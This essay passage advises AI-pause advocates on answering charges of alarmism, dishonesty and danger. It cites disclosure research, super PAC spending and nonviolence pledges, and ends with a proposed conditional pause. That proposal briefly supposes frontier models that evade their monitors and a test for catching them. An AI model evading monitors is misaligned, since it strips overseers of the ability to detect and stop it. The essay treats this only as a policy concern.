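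Research on disclosure suggests that hiding something looks worse than most of the things people hide. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton found in 2016 that people often preferred a prospective date or employee who admitted to bad behaviour over one who declined to answer. But disclosure doesn't make advice any better. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this inflated their advice even more, and the guessers didn't discount it enough.

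Disclosure also undermines the flattering claim that industry far outspent advocates, at least for spending by AI-focused super PACs. By Gage's count, these groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, and those on the side of safety or of populist opposition to AI companies accounted for $44.4 million of it.

### Condemning violence and vetting members

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home. They had to, since silence would have looked like approval, but a condemnation after an attack shows only what a group says in response to press questions. Rules adopted beforehand are better evidence of a group's commitment to nonviolence. In 1963, Martin Luther King's campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, asked demonstrators to sign a card pledging to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart", and volunteers rehearsed how to react when someone hit them.

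Advocates could adopt a written pledge, name a person to receive reports of threats, and set a policy on when to call the police. Vetting slows recruitment, and a group that reads its members' private messages starts to resemble the companies it criticises. Expelling someone also ends the group's chance to notice that he is getting worse. Stop AI was right to warn Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned, but a private conversation with him might have been useful too.

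Nonviolence doesn't protect a group that breaks the law from being called dangerous. In August 2026 a court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher who had helped to organise a Stop AI blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when police cleared it. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes the district attorney, who said the verdict rejected the idea "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". It is hard to see how Kaufmyn endangered the public by sitting in a doorway, but civil disobedience gives prosecutors an opening to make that claim, and campaigners who choose it have to accept that risk.

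### Matching the response to the charge

Advocates can't substitute one response for another, because critics who use these labels may mean that the risk is exaggerated, that the demand for a pause is unacceptable, or that the advocate is dishonest or dangerous. For example, publishing a list of donors won't persuade a listener who thinks the risk is tiny.

| Response | Charge it fits | Main cost |
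|---|---|---|
| Stating the full demand | Dishonesty | Loses people who would accept less |
| Asking openly for less | Unacceptable demand | May not solve the problem |
| Explaining why a charge is false | Any, if evidence exists | Lets critics choose the subject |
| Warning of a specific false attack | Any, if the attack is false | Can breed general suspicion |
| Giving a probability | Exaggerated belief | Others may mock it as a guess |
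| Specifying triggers and an end | Unacceptable demand | Goes out of date and divides supporters |
| Recruiting unlikely allies | Exaggerated belief, dishonesty | Brings in their other views |
| Disclosing funding | Dishonesty | Helps opponents draw links |
| Rules on violence, and vetting | Danger | Slows growth |

None of these responses will stop a critic who gains from using the label whatever the advocate does. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores and Trump attacked Amodei, though neither Bores nor Amodei had asked for a pause. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration went on to attack effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from public concern about AI. Asking for less won't stop opponents like these from applying the label, although it may still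 be worth doing to win over others.

The advocate should speak to the listeners instead. If a critic calls people extremists both for wanting a ban and for wanting incident reports, a voter can't tell from the word which of them the advocate wants. The advocate can show this by quoting what the critic said about Bores, which takes only a sentence or two and doesn't require her to guess at anyone's motives. She still has to answer any argument that came with the insult. Sacks may benefit from mocking the executives, but his worry about a cartel deserves a reply.

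### When the critic is right

Sometimes the critic is right, and using these techniques then means defending a mistake. Advocates can check for this by removing the label and seeing whether a factual claim remains. "Doomers want to ban laptops" is unfair to nearly all advocates of a pause, but a laptop can exceed Stop AI's proposed limit in seconds, and the group should correct the number.

People who fear admitting a mistake probably overestimate the damage. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked scientists in 2015 to imagine that a finding of theirs, or of someone else's, had failed to replicate. The scientists expected to be judged more harshly than they would have judged a colleague, and they generally thought better of a researcher who admitted to being wrong. Voters and hostile journalists may be less forgiving than scientists, and critics can present the *AI 2027* team's revised dates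 as a failed prophecy.

It helps if advocates make a correction as visible as the original claim and say what else changes with it. An advocate who lowered her estimate of extinction risk from 50% to 5%, for example, might still want compulsory testing but no longer a long worldwide pause. If she kept demanding the pause for a new reason, that would suggest the demand had never depended on the evidence.

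### Rewriting "stop AI now"

"Stop AI now" doesn't say which AI, who has to stop, or for how long. A critic can take it to mean switching off hospital software, and the advocate can't prove otherwise. One possible rewrite, with invented terms, is this:

> Government evaluators should test every frontier model that a company trains in the United States. If they find that a model can, without human help, do most of the work of designing a more capable successor, every company must stop training more capable general-purpose models within 30 days. Existing products and narrow systems, such as software that reads scans for cancer, may continue. A company may resume training once it passes a published test showing that it can catch and stop a model that tries to evade its monitors. The stop lapses after six months unless China has accepted equivalent limits that inspectors can check, and after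 two years unless Congress renews it. Inspectors may enter large data centers, and a company that breaks the rule pays a fine of up to a fifth of its annual revenue.

Proposing a pause that ends when companies pass a test answers most of the charge that the demand is unacceptable. The pause would be temporary, would not restrict ordinary users or small companies, and would be enforced through inspections and fines. The proposal also answers Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", because companies would spend the pause trying to pass the test.

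A rule that pauses development only when test results trigger it also answers part of the charge of alarmism, since nobody has to believe that the danger is near to support it. A sceptic like LeCun, who thinks that language models can't plan properly, should expect the tests never to trigger a pause, so the rule would require little more than the testing. The remaining worry is that evaluators will trigger a pause by mistake. If they did so once every ten years and each mistaken pause lasted six months, the average delay would be about 18 days a year.

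The rewrite has obvious weaknesses. Evaluators would have to turn "most of the work" into a score, and there is not yet a universally trusted test for catching evasive models. Employees of the leading companies might help write that test, perhaps so that only their employers could pass it, so critics could still allege regulatory capture. A six-month pause would also give Chinese companies time to catch up if they didn't join it. Andreessen would still say that people will die because of the delay.

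The wording of a proposal for a conditional pause cannot show that the person proposing it is honest. Critics who call the danger a hoax will say that the trigger is a pretext, and those who call advocates a cult will say that the proposal is only their first demand. The second group may be right about some supporters. An advocate who privately wants a permanent ban can still back a conditional pause, but she should disclose that she wants the ban when she proposes the pause.
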